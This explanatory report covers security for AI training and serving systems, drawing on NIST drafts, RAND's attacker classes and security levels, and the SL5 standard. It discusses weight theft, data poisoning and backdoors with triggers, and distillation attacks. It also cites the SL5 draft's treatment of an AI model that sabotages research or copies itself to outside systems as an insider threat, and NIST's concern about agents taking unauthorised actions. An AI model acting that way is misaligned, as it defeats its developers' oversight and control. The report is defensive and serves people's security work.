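# Security engineering for AI training and serving systems, and the specialists it needs

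## The parts of an AI system and what has to be protected

Security engineering for AI protects the data, software, machines and people that produce and run large AI models from theft, tampering and disruption. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from trillions of words of text and then write answers, computer code or instructions for other software. Training, the process of building a model, takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together. Inference, the process of running the finished model to produce outputs, continues for as long as people use the model.

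Security engineering for AI systems draws on ordinary computer security but has few rules of its own yet. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found a lack of settled standards and best practices specific to AI data centres. The draft also maps the machines in these centres.

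### Four zones

The map uses four zones, from a scheme NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers. The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fabric. Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs), and the fabric is the high-speed network that joins them so they work as one machine. The data storage zone holds datasets and saved models. Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone.

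Administrators use the management zone to configure the other machines, schedule jobs and watch for intruders, so an attacker who took control of it could reach those machines too. Most servers have a small separate computer on the main circuit board, called the baseboard management controller. It lets administrators restart the server remotely or replace its firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts these controllers as part of the management plane and warns that a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

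The map covers only the computing equipment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling, and most questions about suppliers and staff to a parallel project.

### From raw text to an answer

Commercial developers publish little about how they build their models, so the best example to follow is a research model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their data, code and intermediate versions. A company would keep most of this material secret. Olmo 3 was also a small project. The team estimates that the larger version cost about $2.75 million in chip time, while RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

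The process starts with collecting other people's text. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories, converted the PDFs to plain text and removed duplicates, which left about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On NIST's map, such material arrives through a data transfer node, a machine in the access zone for moving large files. It is stored in the storage zone and cleaned in the computing zone. An attacker may want to copy the data, especially the parts that a company has paid for or that contain personal records, or to add to it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Because so much of the data comes from the open web, this can happen before the developer has downloaded anything.

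The team selected a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from the pool, using new methods to decide how much to take from each source and how often to repeat the better documents. A rival can download the same web pages but would have to find those proportions by experiment.

A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers, using a fixed table that gives each text fragment its own number. The Olmo team reused a table derived from one of OpenAI's. The table rarely contains anything secret, but the system also uses it to convert every request that users later send, so a tampered copy could change what reaches the model without altering the model itself.

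Training uses the tokens to set the model's weights. These are a long list of numbers, 32 billion of them in the larger Olmo 3, used in a fixed pattern of calculations called the architecture. The weights start as random values. The machines process a batch of text, about eight million tokens at a time for this model, predict each next token and measure the error. From the error they compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. They apply the changes and move on to the next batch. The trained model consists of the weights that result from more than 600,000 such rounds.

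Training on one chip would have taken decades, so for most of the run 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs shared each batch. Each chip computed gradients for its portion, and the chips pooled their results over the fabric every few seconds. Throughout, the fast memory attached to the chips held the weights, the gradients and the current data. An intruder in the computing zone could copy the weights from that memory. Gradients determine how the model changes, so anyone who can alter them as they cross the fabric can alter what the model learns.

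Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can stop a training run of several weeks. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other state needed to resume training from that point. Olmo's software writes checkpoints to disk while training continues, so the chips do not sit idle.

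Checkpoints are kept in the storage zone and are probably the most convenient thing in the system to steal. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Saving checkpoints often reduces the work lost in a crash, but it also creates more copies to guard unless someone deletes the old ones. At two bytes per weight, Olmo's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The largest models take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to detect or prevent.

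The storage system may protect these files less than its owner assumes. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) explains that on most supercomputers the machines connected to the storage enforce the access rules, so a rogue machine that connects gains control of all the files. It could also alter a checkpoint, and training would then resume from the altered version after the next crash.

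A newly trained model only continues text. Fine-tuning, a series of shorter training runs on chosen examples, makes it useful. For the Olmo version that reasons step by step, the team trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its weights. These stages took about nine of the project's 56 days. They also created more copies of the weights to protect. For the worked examples alone, the team ran four settings side by side on 256 chips each, which produced four versions of the model. Researchers need ready access to the weights for such experiments, which makes it harder to keep the weights in few places. The fine-tuning data are also an attractive target because they are small, laborious to make and useful to anyone who already has a model.

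Release means copying the approved weights from storage into the memory of the serving machines, which are again in the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to check permissions, version and approvals before any model goes into production. They are concerned about someone deploying a wrong or unapproved model by accident, but the same check also hinders anyone who swaps the file on purpose. Each new serving site holds another copy of the weights.

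A user's question first reaches the AI gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks who is asking, counts tokens, enforces limits, filters some content and passes the request to an available server. The server then runs inference, producing the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache. This cache encodes the user's conversation, so an attacker who wants private text may look for it there. Guo and Tomlinson note that if a shared accelerator's memory is not properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

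Many services also fetch documents during a request, for instance from a company's files, and give them to the model with the question. Those documents then carry the same risks as the conversation, and so do the logs. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to record queries and answers to detect abuse, but an operator that does so builds up a large archive of what its users have written.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

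Security engineers describe what they protect by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only the people and programs with permission can read something. The standard example of a breach is the theft of a model's weights. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The developer can't then monitor, restrict or recover the stolen copy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

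Integrity means that data and software are as their rightful owners left them. An attacker can compromise a model's integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. They could do this by poisoning data, tampering with a checkpoint or altering training code. Backdoors are hard to detect because no file goes missing, and a model that behaves normally without the trigger may pass its tests. Some defective chips also return wrong results without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption, so a faulty model is not in itself evidence of an attack.

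Availability means that the system works when people need it, and a halted training run is the clearest example of losing it. At the Olmo team's price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,024 idle chips cost about $49,000 a day. Deliberate disruption can be mistaken for an ordinary failure, since training also halts without an attacker. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least one of roughly five days of reinforcement learning to instability. An attacker can also disrupt serving by flooding the gateway with requests designed to use as much computation as possible.

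### Ideas, data and outputs

Weights get most of the attention, though the other assets also need protection. RAND gives two reasons for starting with weights. They concentrate everything the developer has spent on data, chips and research, and access to them is comparatively easy to restrict because they are large files that few people need to read in full.

Research ideas are the hardest to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some need thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. All of these insights can be found in documents, chat messages and people's heads as well as in software. They have considerable value, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level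 of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The report compares stealing a model's weights with stealing ideas, using the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that improves a model using people's judgements of its answers. Stolen weights give a thief the use of one model. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. But stolen ideas can lose their value, sometimes within weeks, when another laboratory finds the same thing. A training recipe is also of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, although a poorly equipped thief might sell it to someone who has them. The main threat to a developer's ideas therefore comes from rivals and states that can already train large models, whereas stolen weights are useful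 to a far wider group.

Training data are harder to rank. RAND points out that developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of much of them. This is less true of private records, licensed collections and purpose-made fine-tuning examples, and privacy law may require the developer to protect some of these regardless of their value to a competitor.

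Outputs are valuable in bulk because an attacker can use a few million answers, paired with their questions, to train a cheaper imitation of the model. This is called a distillation attack. The attacker never accesses the weights and may send only legitimate-looking requests, so a developer that guards only its files will miss it.

### Who controls which part

Several companies usually share the system, and each can secure only what it controls.

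| Party | What it controls | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and code, the weights, the rules on who may read them | That the operator's administrators and the chip maker's firmware leave its memory and files alone |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | The building, the storage, the fabric, the management plane | That customers' programs do not attack the shared machines, and that hardware arrives unaltered |
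| Chip maker | The accelerator's design, firmware and drivers | That operators install its corrections |
| Customer | Its own accounts and keys, its prompts, the documents it connects to the model | That the others keep its text private and run the model they advertise |

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and operators, because each has something to protect from the other two. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on their draft, the draft treats security in shared data centres as a joint responsibility but directs most of its measures at operators. This focus is understandable, since operators run the machines, but it leaves open who has to act when the fault lies with someone else.

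The roles can also overlap. Google designs accelerators, trains models and runs data centres, and a developer that has a data centre to itself need not defend against other tenants. Such a developer still buys most of its hardware from a small number of suppliers, which leaves buyers with little leverage, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. If an accelerator's firmware has a flaw, the chip maker has to write the fix and the operator has to install it, while the developer, whose weights are at risk, may be able to do neither.

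## How the work differs from conventional information security

A company protecting ordinary office systems can usually rely on firewalls where its network meets the internet, monitoring software on every machine, monthly security updates, file access limited to what each employee's job requires, and password changes after a break-in. These measures depend on assumptions about how the computers work, several of which fail in a large training cluster.

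### Traffic inside the cluster

A firewall can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. Much of an office network's traffic does, because staff and customers connect to outside services. In a training cluster, most traffic is "east-west", meaning it runs between machines inside the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that this makes perimeter defenses and dividing a network into guarded segments less useful, and that accelerator fabrics have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules on it.

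Part of the problem is the volume of traffic inside the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe bursts of gradient exchange that congest the fabric during normal training. A full set of gradients is as large as the weights when stored at the same precision, and the chips exchange gradients throughout the run. A thief who copied the weights from one machine to another inside the cluster might therefore not stand out by volume. The same copy would be more conspicuous on its way to the internet, so the perimeter is still a good place to look for theft, though a poor one to look for tampering on the fabric.

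Inspection can also slow the large transfers that do cross the perimeter. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general security controls (safeguards that an auditor can check for) to supercomputers. It suggests that operators can sometimes inspect a duplicate of the traffic while the original passes freely. This keeps the transfer fast, but the operator may learn of an attack only after the data have gone through.

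### Monitoring and updates

Monitoring software uses some of the computing power of the machine it monitors. Hardly anyone notices this on an office laptop, but in training, one slow machine can hold up all the others working on the same batch. Guo and colleagues warn that many machines may log the same event and slow the system down, and that the large data flows can overwhelm standard network-monitoring tools.

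They don't say how large the slowdown is. A 1 per cent slowdown would have added about $27,500 to the estimated $2.75 million cost of Olmo 3, and would add $2 million to a $200 million run. Some developers might accept that price for detecting an intruder, so an operator should measure what a tool costs before ruling it out.

Operators also have to decide which zones to log most heavily. Guo and colleagues rank the management zone first, the access zone second, and the storage and computing zones lower. This order may suit a scientific supercomputer, but an AI developer's model weights are in the storage and computing zones. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring who uses which data and models, and that requires fuller records from both of those zones.

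Security updates also conflict with training. An office computer can restart overnight, but a training run may last longer than company policy allows for installing a fix. Guo and colleagues say only that such jobs need "special handling". Interrupting the run may be less difficult than testing the update. Hardware failures already interrupt long runs, and engineers can resume from a checkpoint. But a test system of the same size, with the same specialised hardware, is often impractical, so a faulty driver may first cause trouble in the real run.

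### Access for researchers

Companies usually restrict their most sensitive files to a few people whose duties seldom change. AI researchers need model weights for experiments that change from week to week, and they write much of the software that reads them. One common control allows only programs on an approved list to run. Guo and colleagues consider this potentially impractical where users write their own software, because someone would have to update the list continuously.

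They suggest running users' programs without administrator rights, separating projects from each other and keeping user software out of the management and storage zones. These measures protect the machines from their users but give the weights less protection, because a researcher's program has to read the checkpoint it works on, and an attacker who takes over the researcher's account can read it too. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, as insiders.

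### Recovery after a theft

When someone steals a password, the company issues a new one and the old one stops working. A developer can't disable stolen model weights this way. Even if it trains a new model, the thief's copy will keep producing the same answers as before.

Some ordinary trade secrets, including source code and drug formulas, also have this problem, though few concentrate so much of a company's investment in one set of files. The developer can still revoke the accounts and keys that give access to the weights, which may stop a theft in progress. Stopping the whole cluster to contain an intruder costs more, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the lost computing time complicates the decision.

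### What existing standards leave out

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation published a comparison of widely used security standards with the needs of AI training. The standards included ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management; SOC 2, a form of audit that many cloud companies undergo; and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. To keep the comparison manageable, the Foundation considered only data centres with a single owner and a single user, built for training the most advanced models.

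It concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls remain necessary. Some of the gaps it identified are technical, such as the missing inspection points in the fabric. Others concern definitions. The standards do not identify weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they provide no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint manipulation. Outside classified sites, they also rarely require enough protection against emanations, stray signals that a well-equipped spy can use to reconstruct data.

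As a result, developers and operators either treat a training cluster like any other data centre or invent their own controls, which outsiders cannot assess consistently. The Foundation recommends starting from the high-impact set of controls in NIST's catalogue, meant for systems whose compromise would do severe harm, and documenting where the fabric and management networks need substitute controls. It also advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and to prepare response plans for stolen weights, altered checkpoints and manipulated training data.

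This is an analysis of documents, so a gap in a standard does not prove that a particular cluster is unprotected. A careful operator could classify checkpoints as critical data under the existing rules, but an auditor following those rules might never ask whether the operator had done so.

### NIST's comparison with supercomputers

NIST came to work on AI data centres through its work on supercomputers, which also join many machines with a fast network and run long jobs. In a presentation on the supercomputer work, Guo (2024) explained that institutions often worked in isolation and could not publish some of what they knew about security. SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), the first result of that work, set out the four-zone map and analysed the threats to each zone.

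The second was SP 800-234, the overlay. An overlay adapts a standard set of controls to one type of system. This one starts from NIST's moderate set, a step below the one the Foundation recommends for AI. Guo and colleagues added guidance or discussion to 60 of its 288 controls and left the other 228 unchanged. Some of them work at the US national laboratories that run such machines. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), appeared in May 2026 and also tailors 60 controls.

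SP 800-239, the draft on AI data centres, builds on both documents. Guo and Tomlinson compared the architecture, hardware, software, workflows and storage of AI data centres with those of supercomputers, and used the differences to identify 14 groups of threats and challenges. They found that the access zone does far more in an AI data centre, because it handles requests from outside users and applications as well as data transfers. Developers rely on other people's datasets and pre-trained models, which may already be poisoned. Some companies also train one model across several sites, so traffic that would otherwise stay inside a building travels over long-distance links where an attacker can intercept it.

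The comparison with supercomputers works well for features that AI systems share with them, such as long jobs and crowded networks, but it can be misleading where the data they hold differs. In discussing backups, Guo and colleagues say that a supercomputer's intermediate results often change and have "little innate value". In AI training, the intermediate results include checkpoints, each of which is a copy of the model.

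The recommendations in SP 800-239 are also less settled than its list of threats. Guo and Tomlinson favour zero trust, an approach that continuously checks every user, device and program, even inside the network. The overlay they build on accepts that supercomputer operators often never ask users to log in again, because doing so can disrupt running work. The draft does not explain how to reconcile the two. It also claims that zero trust prevents model theft even when an attacker has compromised one component. That claim is too strong, because the compromised component may have permission to read the weights.

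The draft does not cover the building, its power or its staff, which it leaves to separate work. An operator could therefore follow all its advice and still have weak protection against a technician with a key to the server room. The programme of NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) shows some of that separate work. It includes a session on facilities and staff, a talk on a broader framework for AI data centres and presentations of two proposed standards, one of them for sites that need to resist nation-state attackers.

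The comment period for SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026. According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017), a web page that the agency still updates, the final version of the overlay came out nine months after comments closed on 4 August 2025. A similar interval would put the final SP 800-239 in about June 2027. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein noted in an August 2026 commentary that government contracts may incorporate the final text, as they have earlier NIST publications.

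In November 2026 NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). The report comes from a separate project on incident response and summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* it may also revise its guidance on logs. One reason for these changes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, is that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions.

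### How much carries over

There is also a good case that the work is less novel than this suggests. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, concludes that the work "still resembles conventional infosec" in its methods and mindset. People in most roles can learn what they need to know about AI on the job, and experienced security engineers will do so more easily than AI specialists will learn security. Some of the threats are familiar too, such as an employee stealing weights by copying files to a personal account, which is one of the guide's examples.

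80,000 Hours adds that AI security needs new techniques because of the technology's speed, scale and unusual properties. It is also trying to persuade experienced people to enter the field, and its main claim is about their skills. An engineer who thinks in a familiar way can still choose an unfamiliar control, so common controls are a more direct test of how the work differs. The overlay's 2025 draft gives the best available evidence for most of these controls.

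| Control | Does it work in a training cluster? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening staff and closing leavers' accounts | Unchanged | Neither task depends on the type of computer |
| Locks and visitor records | Unchanged | The building needs them in any case, though state attackers may call for more |
| Encrypting connections to the outside | Unchanged | Guo and colleagues see no need for special guidance |
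| Login with a second factor | With changes | Users need it to enter, but machines inside may then connect without repeating it |
| Automatic logout | With changes | It suits administrators, but can leave a running job hanging |
| Logging | With changes | Operators have to remove duplicates and choose priorities, which for AI should include access to weights |
| Security updates | With changes | Long runs may outlast the normal deadline |
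| Scanning for known flaws | With changes | One scan may be enough for a group of identical machines |
| Backup | With changes | Copying everything is often impractical, and every extra checkpoint needs protection |
| Incident response plans | With changes | The Foundation for American Innovation wants plans specific to weights, checkpoints and training data |
| Allowing only approved programs | Does not work on research machines | Researchers keep writing new ones |
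| Encrypting all internal traffic | Does not work for now | It may be impractical on current hardware, so operators can use a private network instead |
| Regular integrity checks of all stored files | Does not work | The file systems are too large |
| Inspecting all internal traffic | Does not work on the fabric | The fabric has no inspection points |
| Replacing a secret after theft | Does not work for weights | The stolen copy remains usable |

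Identity checks, updates and logging carry over with changes, so an experienced security team would recognise most of its work. Most of the controls that fail involve examining or approving everything that moves through the cluster or is stored there, which is impractical because of the scale and variety of the work.

The overlay leaves almost four-fifths of its controls unchanged, which seems to suggest even more continuity, but this count gives a rule about visitor records the same weight as one about encrypting the network. The figure is also for supercomputers, and AI systems may need different changes. For example, the overlay leaves all 13 of its incident-response controls unchanged, while NIST now plans to revise its incident-response guidance for AI.

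Conventional experience is most useful for the middle group in the table, but it is also most likely to mislead there. A security engineer will know why a cluster needs updates and logs, but may not know which of them will stall a training run. Guo and colleagues similarly expect auditors to assess supercomputers more effectively if they already know how such systems work.

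## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Before a developer adapts these controls to its cluster, it has to decide which attackers they should stop. A password rule that stops an amateur does little against an intelligence service that has recruited an administrator. Measures that might stop the intelligence service would be wasted on a model nobody wants to steal. Security engineers call this kind of planning threat modelling.

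### The procedure

A developer can do it in five steps.

1. List the assets and every place that holds a copy. RAND (2024) distinguishes five settings for a model: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, service to the public over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. The same weights may be in all five, within reach of different people.
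2. List the attackers who might want each asset, with the money, skill, time and existing access they would bring. Employees and suppliers' staff belong on this list.
3. Estimate which routes each attacker could use, including bribery and burglary as well as hacking.
4. Choose a target for each asset, meaning the strongest attacker that its defences should be likely to stop.
5. Record which attackers, routes and assets the plan leaves out, why, and who accepted the risk.

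A company can aim for different security levels for its weights and its research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. They treat protection for ideas as an addition to protection for weights, partly because someone who can read the weights may be able to work out the methods behind them. This makes it harder to protect ideas at a higher level than weights.

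Engineers can do most of the first three steps. The fourth depends on how much harm a theft would do and how much the company will pay to prevent it, and RAND's scale of levels doesn't determine either.

### RAND's list of attack routes

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides ready-made material for the middle steps. It covers only the theft of weights, so a developer worried about poisoned data or a halted training run has to extend it.

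The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six were government security specialists and six came from the security industry. The rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and seizing the building by military force. A real theft would probably combine several of them.

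The team usually included an attack vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It also included some vectors, mostly specific to AI, that a majority of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few more because several experts testified to attacks that were not public. Readers cannot check this last group, but leaving it out would have biased the list towards attackers who get caught.

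The experts then helped score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for five classes of attacker. RAND calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, with OC1 the weakest. Three routes show how the answers differ:

- Attacking software that its owner has not updated is open to almost anyone, because free and commercial toolkits can probe for known flaws. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.
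- Tampering with hardware before delivery takes physical access, contacts at a manufacturer or a long-term presence. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their study of stolen ideas rated it much harder for OC1 and OC2 than planting bad code in open-source software, which they thought feasible for nearly everyone.
- Reading data from a machine's stray signals is probably a job for a state. RAND's recommended protections against it begin at the level meant for OC4. Its experts disagreed widely, however, about this whole family of attacks.

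Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer worried only about criminals can ignore those eight, but probably not many of the other 30.

The scores estimate whether one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. They help a developer decide which defences it needs, but they do not estimate how likely a well-defended laboratory is to lose its weights. The risk from repeated attempts is also higher than the score for a single operation. If ten groups tried independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 per cent.

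RAND thinks its scores may be too low for states, because many state attacks never become public. A state can also reuse its tools, so one more operation costs it less than the market price of a break-in tool. The analysis mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government might send in the police or the army has a harder problem.

### Capacities and levels

RAND defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

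| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples | Some measures added at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: login with a second factor, access records, software updates |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2: weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
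| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with less money and more access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: restricted ways to use the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Many intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
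| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: a completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The team assigned most measures to levels using a simple rule. If an attack vector scored above 1 for a class of attacker, they put the defence against it at that class's level, or lower if a weaker class could also use the vector. They then adjusted the results with the experts, because measures affect each other and some serve only as a second line of defence.

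The scale does not include insiders until OC3, so a company can meet every SL2 measure and still be exposed to its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same class because stopping either costs about the same, although some of the measures differ.

The budget rises a hundredfold between the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, but RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run only a handful of OC5 operations a year, compared with more than 100 at OC4. A developer that expects state attackers should therefore ask whether its model would be among the few things a leading state wants most. If not, SL4 may be enough, though the answer can change as the model improves.

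The levels are also less exact than the numbering makes them seem. RAND says its lists of measures are benchmarks, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company that says "We are at SL3" could mean that it has adopted the measures on the list, or that it would stop a crime syndicate. The second claim is much stronger, and completing a checklist doesn't prove it. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights doesn't need to break into the main store.

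### Where the laboratories stand

There is little public evidence about which security levels leading laboratories have reached. In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting ideas. They thought developers could probably start on the level 3 measures immediately, which suggests that some had not yet started.

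Neither statement is an audit, and the team that cautiously wrote "might" had sought comments through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The evidence is better for SL5, the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible, and the group now drafting an SL5 standard hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

A reasonable guess is that the leading laboratories meet most of the requirements for SL1 and SL2, meet an unknown share of those for SL3 and SL4, and do not meet SL5. The uncertainty about SL3 matters most for the near future, because that level should stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees. A single rating for a whole laboratory may be misleading, because its research machines, its own data centre and a partner's cloud can have different protections.

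### Who counts as an insider

Some companies publish a list of the attackers they intend to stop. A dispute about Anthropic's list shows how much can depend on one definition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. In the May 2025 version, the company said that models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) would be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal their weights. These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The company excluded about ten non-state groups with resources similar to a state's, states that specifically target Anthropic, and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have access to systems that process model weights, or can request it for a limited time.

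Late that year a critic argued in public that Anthropic was probably not meeting this commitment, which covered attacks by corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also build their own AI models. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights and could give it physical access to the machines. The critic argued that a competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.

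Anthropic staff replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud it used. They also said that the scenario was out of scope, because people with access at a partner counted as sophisticated insiders, and that no partner was likely to attempt such a theft. Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology, pointing out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own administrators cannot read customers' data.

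The critic answered that few readers would take "insider" to include another company's executives. If it covered everyone who could access the machines, the exclusion might apply to thousands of people, when readers had expected perhaps 50 to 100. A member of Anthropic's staff said that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to the systems that process the weights. He said he would press for clearer wording.

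The critic was right that the wording was unclear. Under the narrower reading, an executive with no authority to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not cover him. The claim that a team could extract the weights is less certain. Restrictions on administrators do not by themselves stop someone from opening the machine, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial threat models for current AI chips exclude physical attacks. But nobody in the exchange demonstrated such a theft, and the critic thought an attempt unlikely.

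Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the dispute concerns the earlier wording. The May 2025 definition also makes it harder to compare ASL-3 with SL3. RAND's OC3 includes a senior member of the research team who turns against the company, and under that definition this person could be a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic had excluded. A developer can avoid such disputes by listing exclusions by employer, role and type of access, for example "a cloud provider's technicians with physical access to serving machines".

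### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group has about 100 members, including government specialists, data-centre companies and security engineers from leading AI laboratories. In March 2026 the task force published version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary draft that no laboratory is obliged to follow. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but this does not mean that either endorses the standard.

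Thiergart and colleagues assume RAND's strongest attacker, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The laboratory they consider is close to automating its own AI research. It would get more of its value from using its best model internally and less from selling access to it, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work.

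They protect more than RAND did. Besides the weights, they cover research software, the data that goes into models and the models' outputs, and they aim to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. They also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to that threat.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of controls that the supercomputer overlay also adapts. Thiergart and colleagues chose it because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay lists only what is new or different. An organisation that followed version 0.1 alone would be far from SL5, because it would lack most of the ordinary controls, which the group assumes are already in place. The group plans to map those controls in later versions, starting from US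 defence requirements for classified cloud systems.

For now it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and a staff-vetting organisation, so that a laboratory can do this slow work in advance and then switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs to. RAND normally advises a company to finish one level before paying for the next, but says that a company that must climb several levels in a few years may have to start the slowest measures early.

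The threats a laboratory chooses to defend against affect even the design of its building. Thiergart and colleagues start from the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information, and select from them according to whether the laboratory mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, stolen ideas and misbehaving models. A laboratory that changes its mind about these threats after construction may have to rebuild.

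They list three open questions as the most important:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need a government's help or new legal powers?
- Can anyone reliably detect harmful content that a skilled attacker has planted in incoming data?
- Can encryption protect long-distance links between sites against a state? If not, large transfers between the zones that hold weights would have to travel on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

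On the second question, Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft requires laboratories to isolate and screen incoming data and to invest in detection research, but a laboratory that did all of this could still be vulnerable to attack by this route.

### Whether SL5 is achievable, and what it would cost

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. It thought that existing products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that developers would need new equipment and probably help from national security agencies. But RAND also said it had left out measures that depended on new research or might prove impossible, so it regarded SL5 as a large engineering project.

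The Task Force makes the project more manageable by removing the internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues describe an isolated network that supports only development, training and internal use. This removes many routes for an attacker, but a laboratory could not sell online access to a model that it kept there. Whether it could afford that depends on whether internal use becomes the main source of value, as forecast. A laboratory that still needed revenue from its best model would have to make it available to customers online, as RAND had assumed, and RAND said that doing this at SL5 needed more research and development.

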